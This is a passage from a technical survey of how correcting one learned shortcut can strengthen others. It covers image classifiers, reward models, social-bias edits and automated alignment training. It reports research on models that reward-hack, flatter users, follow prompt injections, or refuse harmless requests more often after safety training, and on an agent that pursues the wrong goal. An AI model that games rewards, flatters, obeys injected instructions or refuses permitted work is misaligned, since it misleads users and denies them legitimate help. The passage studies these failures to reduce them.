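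A common way to find such a step is to compute each group's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and take the shortest weighted average of these gradients. With gradients of (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the plain average is (1.5, 0.5), and a small step against it raises the second loss. The shortest weighted average uses weights of 3/13 and 10/13 and is about (0.15, 0.77). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. An empty group has no gradient, so this approach also needs images from every group.

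### Adding the shortcut's features during training

BAdd, the method that Sarridis and colleagues propose, also uses a label for each shortcut but does not divide the data into groups. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate network to predict the shortcuts from the image, and keep its internal features, $b$.
2. Train the main network with $b$ added to its own features, $h$, just before the last layer, so that the prediction is $\text{softmax}(W(h+b)+\rho)$, where $W$ and $\rho$ are the last layer's weights and constants.
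3. Drop $b$ and retrain the last layer on $h$ alone.

Sarridis and colleagues explain why they give the network the shortcut it is supposed to ignore. In standard training, when an image with a misleading background pushes the network toward the core feature, the loss rises on the far more numerous images with a helpful background, and the next few updates push the network back. With $b$ added, the network already classifies those common images correctly, so they have little influence on $h$, and the images with misleading cues provide most of the training signal. The product of experts for text models works similarly, but combines predictions instead of features.

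How the features are combined strongly affects accuracy. On digits with a single colour shortcut that matched the label in 99.9% of training images, adding $b$ gave 91.7% accuracy, while attaching it as extra inputs to the last layer gave 36.5%. With separate inputs, the last layer can put almost no weight on $b$, which amounts to standard training.

BAdd raised accuracy on digits with two colour shortcuts from 82.5% to 95.6% when each colour matched the label 90% of the time, and from 25.5% to 69.5% when each matched 99% of the time. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 91.1% to 95.1% on images where lipstick was a misleading cue, and from 86.7% to 92.7% on images where heavy makeup was.

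Sarridis and colleagues also report the separate gaps for UrbanCars, which would show a loss in one flip group that these averages could hide. The background gap was −4.3 percentage points, the object gap −1.6 and the combined gap −3.9, with 91.0% accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy was therefore between 86.7% and 89.4% in all three groups with a misleading cue. The comparison figures in their table match those Li and colleagues had published, and the table doesn't include a standard-trained network with BAdd's training settings. Readers therefore can't use it to work out exactly how much BAdd improved each group.

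BAdd can learn from a second dataset that has the shortcut labels, so the main dataset doesn't need them. But someone still has to name each shortcut. The network that predicts a shortcut could also pick up the core feature, since the two are correlated in training. Adding its features would then weaken the main network's training signal for learning the core feature.

### Adding several sets of features and suppressing them later

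GMBM (Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation), which Dwivedi and colleagues propose, extends this idea with one encoder per shortcut, a network trained to predict that shortcut's label. In its first stage, GMBM adds a weighted sum of the encoders' features to the main network's features. The weight for shortcut $j$ depends on how closely its features $b_j$ point in the same direction as $h$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\cos(h,b_j)}}{\sum_m e^{\cos(h,b_m)}}$$

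If the similarities are 0.8 for the background and 0.2 for the watermark, their weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, so with two shortcuts each weight stays between about 0.12 and 0.88. GMBM therefore always gives every labelled shortcut some weight.

In the second stage, the classifier uses only $h$, while the frozen encoders show which directions in the features correspond to shortcuts. GMBM takes the part of each $b_j$ that is perpendicular to $h$, called $l_j$, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$:

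$$\lambda \sum_j \big(\nabla_h L \cdot l_j\big)^2$$

The penalty is large if a small change to $h$ in a shortcut's direction would change the loss a lot. Dwivedi and colleagues write that this enforces provable invariance to the known shortcuts, but a penalty with a weight of 0.01 only discourages sensitivity. The penalty also shrinks when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, so for the same reliance on the shortcut, the penalty is 2,500 times smaller at 99% confidence than at 50%. If a network is confident because a shortcut agrees with the label, the penalty would be almost zero.

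In the two-colour digit test with 99% correlations, GMBM scored about five points above BAdd's published result. On the COCO photographs, GMBM's accuracy where sports objects mislead was 83.9%, compared with 77.8% for BAdd and 64.6% for standard training. For kitchen objects, the paper reports GMBM's accuracy as 83.35% in its table but 82.35% in its text. BAdd scored 83.05%, so GMBM did better there only if the table is right.

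The CelebA comparison seems to combine results from two test protocols. Dwivedi and colleagues used 30% of the test images and report lower accuracies for standard training and BAdd than Sarridis and colleagues do in the BAdd paper, but their figures for four other methods are identical to that paper's. This makes GMBM's lead over BAdd more credible than its lead over the other four. On images where a shortcut is misleading, GMBM beat BAdd by only 1 to 1.5 points.

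GMBM's main results don't separate the contributions of its two stages or show accuracy by flip group, so they are weaker evidence against the whac-a-mole effect than BAdd's results on UrbanCars. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that GMBM needs labels for every shortcut during training and has trouble with cues that are almost inseparable from the label, such as makeup and gender.

### One last layer for each kind of shortcut

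Last Layer Ensemble, proposed by Li and colleagues, requires someone to list the kinds of shortcut and supply an augmentation that alters each one, but it does not need shortcut labels for individual images. For ImageNet, the augmentations were random watermarks, new textures and new backgrounds.

The network has one shared set of features and several last layers. One layer trains on unaltered images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of augmentation. Another small classifier learns to recognise which augmentation an image has. At test time, its probabilities determine how much each layer contributes:

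$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

Here $z_d$ is the score from the layer trained on augmentation $d$. If an image appears to have an added watermark, its prediction comes mostly from the layer trained on watermarked images. If the shared features are also being trained, the method keeps the augmentation classifier from updating them, because those updates would train them to encode the shortcuts.

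Li and colleagues use separate layers because one augmentation can interfere with another, as when a new texture makes a watermark easier to see.

On UrbanCars, accuracy was 2.1 points lower with a misleading background than on the training mix, 2.7 points lower with a misleading object and 5.9 points lower with both. With standard training, the drops were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. Accuracy on the training mix was 96.7%, less than a point below standard training, so the smaller drops reflect real gains on images with misleading cues.

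For ImageNet, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. All versions used the same frozen ResNet-50 features.

| Version | Watermark drop | Carton gap | Stylised gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard last layer | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −56.22 | −5.19 |
| One last layer, all augmentations | −6.71 | +18 | −66.81 | −52.55 | −5.08 |
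| Several layers, plain average | −17.77 | +36 | −66.45 | −53.58 | −4.81 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.18 | +10 | −61.20 | −54.89 | −3.82 |

A single last layer trained on all the augmentations narrowed every gap, though the background gap only slightly. Covering all three shortcuts was therefore enough to avoid the whac-a-mole effect here, and the ensemble mainly made the improvements larger. Averaging the layers equally worked badly for watermarks, probably because most of the layers had never trained on watermarked images.

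The full method also worked with a stronger pretrained network, a vision transformer called MAE. In the smaller of the two versions tested, the carton gap shrank from +24 to +6 and the background gap from −4.45 to −3.70, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

### A shortcut that is not on the list

The ensemble has no layer for a shortcut that nobody listed. If an unlisted cue still predicts the label in every augmented version of the training set, all the last layers can learn to use it. The augmentation classifier then can't help, because it only chooses among those layers. In Alavi's experiment with eight planted shortcuts, covering four did nothing to correct the others, which suggests that the ensemble would also leave unlisted shortcuts uncorrected.

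Last Layer Ensemble may also help less with image changes it was not trained on. It narrowed the gap on Stylised ImageNet, which uses the same kind of texture change as the training augmentation, by about eight points. On ImageNet-R, whose renditions were unlike anything in that augmentation, it narrowed the gap by only 1.3 points. Both simpler versions of the method did better on ImageNet-R, and the augmentation classifier may have sent these unfamiliar images to the wrong layers.

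The design also isn't well suited to images with two misleading cues. If each layer trains on one augmentation, no layer learns to ignore both the background and the object. The shared features can partly make up for this when the whole network trains, as it did on UrbanCars, but the combined gap there was still the largest of the three.

The augmentations need preparation too. Sarridis and colleagues point out that replacing a background requires outlines of the objects, which many datasets don't have.

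### Choosing from a long list of candidate labels

Medical datasets often include many labels that might mark a shortcut. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. A hospital may record the camera type, the patient's age and sex, and other illnesses. Their method identifies which of these labels mark shortcuts, then trains a model to ignore the corresponding cues.

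A label matters if it is correlated with the diagnosis and directly affects the image. Camera type meets both conditions if sicker patients tend to go to clinics with different cameras. Kidney disease often occurs with retinopathy, but if it doesn't directly affect the image, correcting for it is unnecessary.

Leaving out irrelevant labels keeps the number of groups manageable. Ten binary labels and a binary diagnosis produce 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty. If only three of the labels matter, the other seven can be dropped, which leaves 16 groups.

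Zheng and Makar apply two tests to each candidate label:

- They discard the label if it is independent of the diagnosis once all the other labels are known.
- They keep a remaining label only if the image still depends on it once the diagnosis and all the other labels are known.

The second test is hard to run on a photograph with thousands of pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the candidate labels from the image. They then run the test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the image.

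Zheng and Makar weight the training records to break the link between the selected labels and the diagnosis. They shuffle the diagnoses and train a classifier to distinguish shuffled records from original ones. If the classifier gives a record a probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, its training weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. For a single binary shortcut, this gives the same weights as Makar's earlier method. Shuffling also works for many labels at once and for continuous labels such as age. Zheng and Makar combine the weights with an extended form of the earlier penalty, and report good accuracy both on data like the training data and on shifted data, in a partly simulated benchmark and a medical task.

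This approach could help with the whac-a-mole effect because it selects shortcuts from the data instead of from a model's current behaviour. Testing a network can miss a shortcut the network has not yet learned to use, like the grating in one of Alavi's runs, but testing the data for a link between the cue and the label could find it.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The shortcut must be among the recorded labels, and the image must contain enough information to predict it. For binary labels, some network of the chosen type must be able to predict the relevant labels with an error rate below the smallest group's share of the data. In UrbanCars, that group has 10 of the 8,000 training images, so the error rate would have to be below 0.125%.

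Labels that nearly duplicate each other pose another risk. Suppose each clinic uses only one type of camera and each type appears in only one clinic. The camera type then adds no information about the diagnosis once the clinic is known, and vice versa. The first test would discard both labels and leave the shortcut uncorrected. Natural datasets often have such overlaps, so someone would need to merge near-duplicate labels before running the tests.

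### Finding shortcuts by editing images

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), needs possible edits instead of shortcut labels. Each round has five steps:

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to held-out images, and use an automatic validator to reject edits that change the object.
3. Measure how much each kind moves the network's score, and keep those that move it significantly more than harmless edits such as a horizontal flip.
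4. Audit a sample of accepted edits, and discard a kind if too many may have changed the correct label.
5. Retrain the network on images with the remaining edits.

The rounds continue until no new kind of edit has a larger effect than the harmless edits. Repeating the rounds can reveal a shortcut that a stronger one had hidden. In one run on the bird images, an automated version of PEEL identified the watermark only in the second round, after training had addressed the background.

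The audit is necessary because a large effect on the score doesn't prove that a cue is a shortcut; replacing the bird itself also has a large effect. Alavi included this edit as a trap, and the audit found that all 50 sampled bird swaps had changed the correct answer. Without the audit, PEEL would have trained the network to ignore birds as well as backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6% when the audit was omitted.

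If an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones, the true share of bad edits could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. PEEL's cutoff for this upper limit is 15%. That cutoff is strict enough when training covers both of the bird dataset's shortcuts, because training can then tolerate about 21% bad edits. When training covers only the background, it can tolerate only about 3%, and confirming a share that low would take 99 edits without an error. The audit is therefore least reliable when some shortcuts remain uncovered. Alavi's audits were also automatic, using known image layers or a second model instead of human reviewers.

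PEEL also produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error rate when the accepted edits are applied to the images. The limit is the network's ordinary error plus the largest share of predictions that any one kind of edit changes, with corrections for sampling error and bad edits. It holds when each image receives one edit, even if different images receive different kinds, but not when one image receives several. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for images where both shortcuts mislead, the group that matters most for the worst case.

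### UrbanCars under one protocol

Alavi compared PEEL with other methods on the rebuilt UrbanCars dataset, using the same network and training setup for each. The two edit-based results with a full set of gap values use exact edits.

| Method | Information about shortcuts | Training mix (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
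| GroupDRO | Labels for both | 95.0 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5 |
| DFR | Validation labels for both | 94.2 | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9 |
| ShortcutProbe | No shortcut labels, balanced validation images | 94.3 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5 |
| PEEL, edits listed by hand | Exact edits | 97.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1 |
| PEEL, edits chosen from mistakes | Library of exact edits | 97.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | 94.1 |
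| PEEL, generated edits | Image editor and validator | – | – | – | – | 72.0 |

With exact edits, PEEL can place any car in front of any background, which gives it as many examples as it needs of even the rarest group. GroupDRO has only ten training images per class in which both shortcuts mislead. The 94.1% therefore does not mean that PEEL needs less information than GroupDRO. Alavi also did not tune the settings of the competing methods, so some might do better if tuned.

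When PEEL used an image generator instead of exact edits, its worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% over three runs, ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. This was much better than standard training but worse than both methods that used shortcut labels. Many of the generated edits failed to change the type of background. On CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender is the shortcut, the generated edits did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for standard training, and PEEL kept no edits in two of the three runs.

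ShortcutProbe (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) did surprisingly well without edits or shortcut labels. It learns directions in the features that seem to represent shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to depend on them less. But it does this on the UrbanCars validation set, where neither the background nor the object predicts the label, so the choice of images provides information about the core feature even without shortcut labels.

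On Spawrious, where Alavi had to take validation images from the training data, ShortcutProbe did no better than standard training. But on CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4% without a specially balanced validation set, so having such a set can't explain all of its success.

### Selecting an edit is not the same as discovering a shortcut

The version of PEEL that chooses edits from the network's mistakes starts without a list of suspected shortcuts. It compares images that the network gets wrong, or almost gets wrong, with training images that the network classifies confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and language models turn the differences into hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes are more common among the mistakes".

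With exact edits, however, a language model matches each hypothesis to an operation from a fixed library. The library contains the background swap, watermark switch and object swap needed for the benchmarks' planted shortcuts. The 94.1% result therefore shows that the system can choose the right operation based on its mistakes, but not that it could invent an edit for a shortcut the benchmarks' designers had not anticipated.

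The statistical test contributed less to this choice than the procedure suggests. In the first round, it confirmed all 89 hypotheses that had a matching operation. The language model filtered out hypotheses about things like sailboats and seagulls because it found no matching operation for them.

Alavi later found that the test was too easy to pass. The images already had unusually high or low scores, so almost any large edit tended to move them toward the middle. Of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, 10 passed. So did 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts that training had already covered. Comparing each edit with a placebo of the same kind eliminated both problems without changing the first-round choices. But Alavi made this change after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

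Alavi used a keyword score fixed in advance to measure how well the hypotheses named the true shortcuts, and the results were mixed. For the first training run, two of five datasets counted as successes under the strict rule, and four did when plurals were also accepted.

### Why unaided identification is impossible in general

A method can't identify the core cue without outside information or assumptions. In the earlier example of a waterbird on land, the correct answer depends on whether the bird or the background defines the label.

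Both interpretations can fit the same training images and labels, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. Alavi's proof about two conflicting cues therefore applies to training sets of any size.

The cue that predicts the label most reliably may not be the core feature. In Alavi's cat and dog images, every shortcut was a stronger cue than the animal, so a method that relied on the best predictor would have kept a shortcut and discarded the animal.

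Methods that infer shortcuts from training data alone have to make some assumption to identify them, often that a network learns shortcuts before the core feature. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with standard training, 25.1% with EIIL and 32.3% with SPARE.

Alavi also tested a network trained to search for edits that change the classifier's prediction, and used CLIP to check whether the object was still recognisable. This method reached 24.0%, which is within the variation between runs. The editing network learned to paint over the object, but CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. With a perfect validator, the search found almost no usable edits.

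Le and colleagues tested PRUSC, their method that needs no group labels, on CelebA. They report that PRUSC was considerably more accurate than the other methods they tested, including GroupDRO and DFR, on the groups where standard training did worst. But they formed groups from one attribute at a time, so the results don't show whether PRUSC also works when a model can use several attributes as shortcuts at once.

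Alavi also ran the mistake-based version of PEEL without class labels, looking instead for images on which a network was unsure or two networks disagreed. In all nine runs with exact edits, this version confirmed the same operations as the one with labels. The outside information came from the library of edits. An edit that replaces the background but not the bird is useful only because someone has already decided that the bird is the core feature.

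## Correcting one bias in language models and reward models

Classifiers learn from labels that give the correct answer. When a language model writes whole paragraphs, there is rarely a single correct output, so developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. A reward model is a network trained on these choices to score any answer. Further training pushes the language model toward answers that score higher, including those that score well because of a shortcut.

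### How length and flattery earn points

A reward model's scores usually predict a choice through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $W$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. If the first answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that people choose it is 73%. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so any feature more common among the chosen answers can come to raise the score, whether or not it was the reason people chose them.

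Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Length can become a shortcut because longer answers are often more thorough, and flattery can become one because people may like answers that agree with them. A confident tone could raise an answer's score in the same way, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test it.

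A list is sometimes the better format, so a preference for lists isn't necessarily a mistake. The team therefore compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

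Four reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people. The models preferred jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Their preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker. General-purpose language models acting as judges preferred flattery in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

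### Five corrections, each tested on its own bias

To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither answer showed it. They used GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer, which was left unchanged. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 new pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

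| Corrected bias | Change in how often the model prefers it | Change in how often the model disagrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List format | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

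Both increases in disagreement were in biases that the training targeted, so they are not side effects on other biases. The reward models' preference for lists and flattery was already no stronger than people's, so the correction pushed it too far. The intervals for both increases also include zero.

The paper has five corrections and five tests, but of the 25 possible combinations it reports only the five in which the test matches the correction, so it provides no evidence for or against the whac-a-mole effect. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, but a general score can't show whether a model corrected for length now gives more points for lists.

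The way the team built the pairs could strengthen or weaken the other biases. The chosen answer is unchanged, so if it is formatted as a list and the rejected one isn't, training on the new pair still rewards lists. But rewriting one feature can also change another. In the paper's example of jargon, the technical sentence has 15 words and the plain one has nine, so training against jargon might also weaken the preference for length.

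Bharadwaj and colleagues also corrected the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. The preference for longer answers fell to 45.2%, for jargon to just over 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. The first two results are nearly the same as when each bias was corrected separately, but the preference for vagueness fell about seven points less. Correcting the three together caused no obvious conflict between them, but this experiment didn't test how correcting only one affects the others.

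### From the reward model to the language model

A reward model also differs from a classifier because a language model is trained to get higher scores from it. Correcting one bias in the reward model could therefore change the language model's behaviour even if the reward model's other preferences stayed the same.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit increase in quality, 2 per unit increase in length and 2 per unit increase in list formatting. If the language model can move a straight-line distance of 3 from its starting point, it gains the most reward by moving 1 unit in quality, 2 in length and 2 in lists. If the reward model stops giving points for length, the language model gains the most by moving about 1.3 units in quality and 2.7 in lists. It therefore writes more lists, even though the reward for lists hasn't changed.

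This depends on the fixed distance. If training subtracts half the squared distance from the score, the best move is 1, 2 and 2 when length is rewarded and 1, 0 and 2 when it isn't, so removing the length reward doesn't change the use of lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train language models with their corrected reward models, so we can't tell from their results which case is closer to practice.

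### Four social biases

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* directly measured the side effects of correcting social bias. It corrected ten language models, with between one and seven billion parameters, for one type of stereotype at a time, then tested them for stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion.

The test was StereoSet, which gives a sentence about a person followed by three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is irrelevant. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the contradicting one, so 50 is neutral. The language score, LMS, is the percentage in which it finds at least one of those two more probable than the irrelevant continuation. A combined score called ICAT multiplies them:

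$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Two of the four corrections subtract a "bias direction" from the model's activations, one in a single layer and the other in the last five layers. The third, BiasEdit, makes small changes to the weights. The fourth adds examples and an instruction to avoid the stereotype.

Correcting ten models with each of four methods for each of four biases gave 160 corrected models and 480 tests on biases that the correction had not targeted. ICAT got significantly worse in 31.5% of those tests. It improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the 160 cases. Correcting for race, for example, lowered the average ICAT for profession by 3.20 points and for race itself by 1.70.

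ICAT can fall even when a model becomes less stereotyped, if its language score also drops. For example, a model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If correction lowers those scores to 78 and 55, the model is less stereotyped, but its ICAT falls to 70.2. The language score fell on average in seven of the ten models, so some of the 31.5% probably reflects damage to general language ability.

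Many of the corrections also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of cases, but the other three methods did so in only 35% to 45%. Across all four methods, the score fell in 78 of 160 cases, about what random changes would produce. Worse results elsewhere are an example of the whac-a-mole effect only if the correction reduced the bias it targeted.

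The paper also plots the change in the targeted stereotype score against the change in the others, which addresses the question more directly. The text reports a dense cluster of cases in which the targeted score improved and other biases got worse. But it gives no count, and its names for the corners of the plot don't match the axes described in the caption.

Some side effects were beneficial. The three largest improvements on untargeted biases all came from BiasEdit, though in one of them the language score fell by more than 20%. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, perhaps because it has only 78 examples, compared with 976 for race. With a language score of 90, a change in the model's preference on a single religion example moves ICAT by about 2.3 points.

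### Why subtracting one direction can move another

The paper attributes the side effects to entangled representations, meaning that a model does not store race, gender and religion separately. For the two methods that subtract a direction, a short calculation shows what this implies. Let $h$ be the model's internal activations and let $v$ and $u$ be directions of length one for race and religion. Subtracting the race direction gives

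$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad h' \cdot u = h \cdot u - (h \cdot v)(u \cdot v)$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, $u \cdot v$ is zero and the religion component stays the same. Suppose the race component is 2 and the religion component is 1. An overlap $u \cdot v$ of 0.3 lowers the religion component to 0.4, while an overlap of −0.3 raises it to 1.6. The same method can therefore reduce or increase an untargeted bias, depending on how the directions overlap.

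Neither the subtraction methods nor the added instruction in *No Free Lunch* retrains the language model. In Khani and Liang's linear model, by contrast, refitting to the same data gives a remaining shortcut a larger share of the prediction. *No Free Lunch* is therefore good evidence that interventions on one social bias can affect others, but weaker evidence about what happens when training removes a shortcut.

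### Training away one unwanted behaviour

Developers also train models to stop particular behaviours, such as deceiving users or complying with harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten such failures. The agents worked on one failure at a time in open models of two to seven billion parameters. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five benchmarks for that failure, and tried again.

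For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But each of these benchmarks tested the same failure in new situations, and so did the follow-up audits, in which another model held conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. For deception, the team treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, and the unseen benchmark tested only the one the agents had worked on. Nobody checked whether a model trained to resist jailbreaks, for instance, had become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

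Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another failure could emerge in these runs without affecting the score, so success on all ten targets is not evidence against the whac-a-mole effect. Testing each of the ten models before and after correction on the benchmarks for the other nine failures would give 90 measurements of side effects.

The team measured three general abilities. One of them, accuracy at following precise instructions such as a required format, fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops in ten runs are unlikely to be chance alone. The team's check would typically have detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

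One proposed method for countering deception suggests how this happens. If training teaches a model to ignore misleading text added to a question, the model may also ignore a harmless request about format, because that is added text too. This failure resembles an edit that damages the core feature while removing a shortcut. To prevent it, the method included pairs of examples that were identical except for whether an added statement was true, along with format requests that the model had to obey.

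### Correcting one version of a failure

A smaller experiment from the same team did test the correction on benchmarks other than the target, but only for one type of failure, prompt injection. In this attack, instructions are hidden in material a model is processing, such as a web page. The agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, where their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap. The negative figure means the corrected model did worse than the untrained one.

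Three teams of agents each worked on jailbreaks using a different benchmark. On average, the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the agents had not used. Each winning method improved results on one unseen benchmark and worsened them on two. Zhou and Bansal found the same lack of transfer in their text models, where training against artificial negation phrases barely helped with natural ones.

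These results explain why the main runs scored agents on several benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another, the arithmetic mean is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. Agents therefore had to improve on every version of the failure that the team had thought to include.

### The same training, opposite effects

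Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related versions of a question, using the model's own outputs instead of human-written ones. Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of how reducing one failure can worsen another. They refer to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, in which Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of the method on 108 models they had first trained to misbehave.

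Each model had one of four induced failures. Some had learned to exploit loopholes in how their work was scored (reward hacking), and others had learned sycophancy. The sycophantic models were trained on arithmetic problems where the user proposed an answer that was always right, so they could learn the shortcut of agreeing without doing the arithmetic. In the test, the user's answers were wrong.

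The most effective versions of consistency training reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the version, and rose more often than it fell. Broad misbehavior caused by training on narrow bad advice usually became less common. Reliance on a planted word in restaurant reviews changed little.

Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes misaligned answers more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned. Suppose the score is the model's confidence, and the model gives a sycophantic answer 40% of the time. If it is always more confident in sycophantic answers than in honest ones, the most confident of three answers is sycophantic with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If it is always less confident in sycophantic answers,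 the probability falls to 0.4³, or about 6%.

Training on the model's own answers without selection produced much of the reduction in failures such as reward hacking. Selecting and refining answers contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

The results show that one training method can have opposite effects on different failures, but they do not show a trade-off within one model. Africa and Mani measured each model on the failure they had induced in it. They did not report whether a model became more sycophantic as its reward hacking declined, the change a whac-a-mole effect would produce.

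### Ten behaviours in one objective

Chen and colleagues looked for trade-offs more directly in two further experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and every version they submitted went through 548 adversarial conversations and was scored for ten kinds of harm. The score rewarded improvement on many of these harms, and a check rejected any version that got significantly worse on one.

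The average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one. Ratings improved for all ten kinds of harm in 116 of 340 submissions for the smaller model and 141 of 227 for the larger. Small losses were common. For example, the rating for help with dangerous activities got worse in 135 submissions for the smaller model and 51 for the larger. But the check for significant losses rejected only two submissions for the smaller model and none for the larger.

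Chen and colleagues conclude that working on all ten behaviours does not force the agents into whack-a-mole among them. This null result for joint training matches the UrbanCars runs with labels for both shortcuts, where no gap was wider than in standard training. It does not show what would happen if the agents corrected only one behaviour, because every submission aimed to improve all ten.

The choice of behaviours probably made trade-offs less likely. At least five of the ten concern content that a model can refuse to produce, such as sexual material, harassment and instructions for self-harm. A model that refuses more often improves on all of these at once. The list left out reward hacking, prompt injection and power seeking, which were among the ten failures in the single-target runs. Refusing is a less obvious solution to those three.

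For the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had become more likely to refuse harmless requests, as had 84 of the 90 for the larger model. The highest-scoring rejected submission for the smaller model did better than the eventual winner on nine of the ten kinds of harm, but its rating for unnecessary refusal rose from 1.01 to 1.87, where 1 means none. Without a separate test for refusal, the agents' best-scoring models would have been safer but less helpful.

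The team used a similar procedure on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher, the best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Methods again had to pass checks on all ten failures and on refusal, so the team excluded any with a large measured side effect before choosing the best one.

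## Does the effect predict that patching learned proxies one at a time fails?

The whac-a-mole effect seems to support a pessimistic argument about correcting AI systems:

1. A system's learned goal, or its estimate of reward, rests on several proxies that went together with the intended goal in training.
2. A patch covers one of these proxies.
3. The others keep their influence or gain more.
4. Deployment or further optimisation reaches cases where the others diverge from the intended goal.
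5. Patching one proxy at a time therefore fails.

"Fails" can mean two things. The weak conclusion is that a patch can make the system worse in some cases, which the experiments on classifiers already support. The strong conclusion is that however many patches developers apply, the system still relies on some proxy that gives wrong results. That conclusion also depends on how systems behave when they choose actions and search for high scores.

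### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the results of its actions, to train agents on CoinRun. In this video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

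This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward contained no mistake, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, and the first was apparently easier to learn.

The agent had learned two proxies. Its training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with the highest just before the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. But when the team made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

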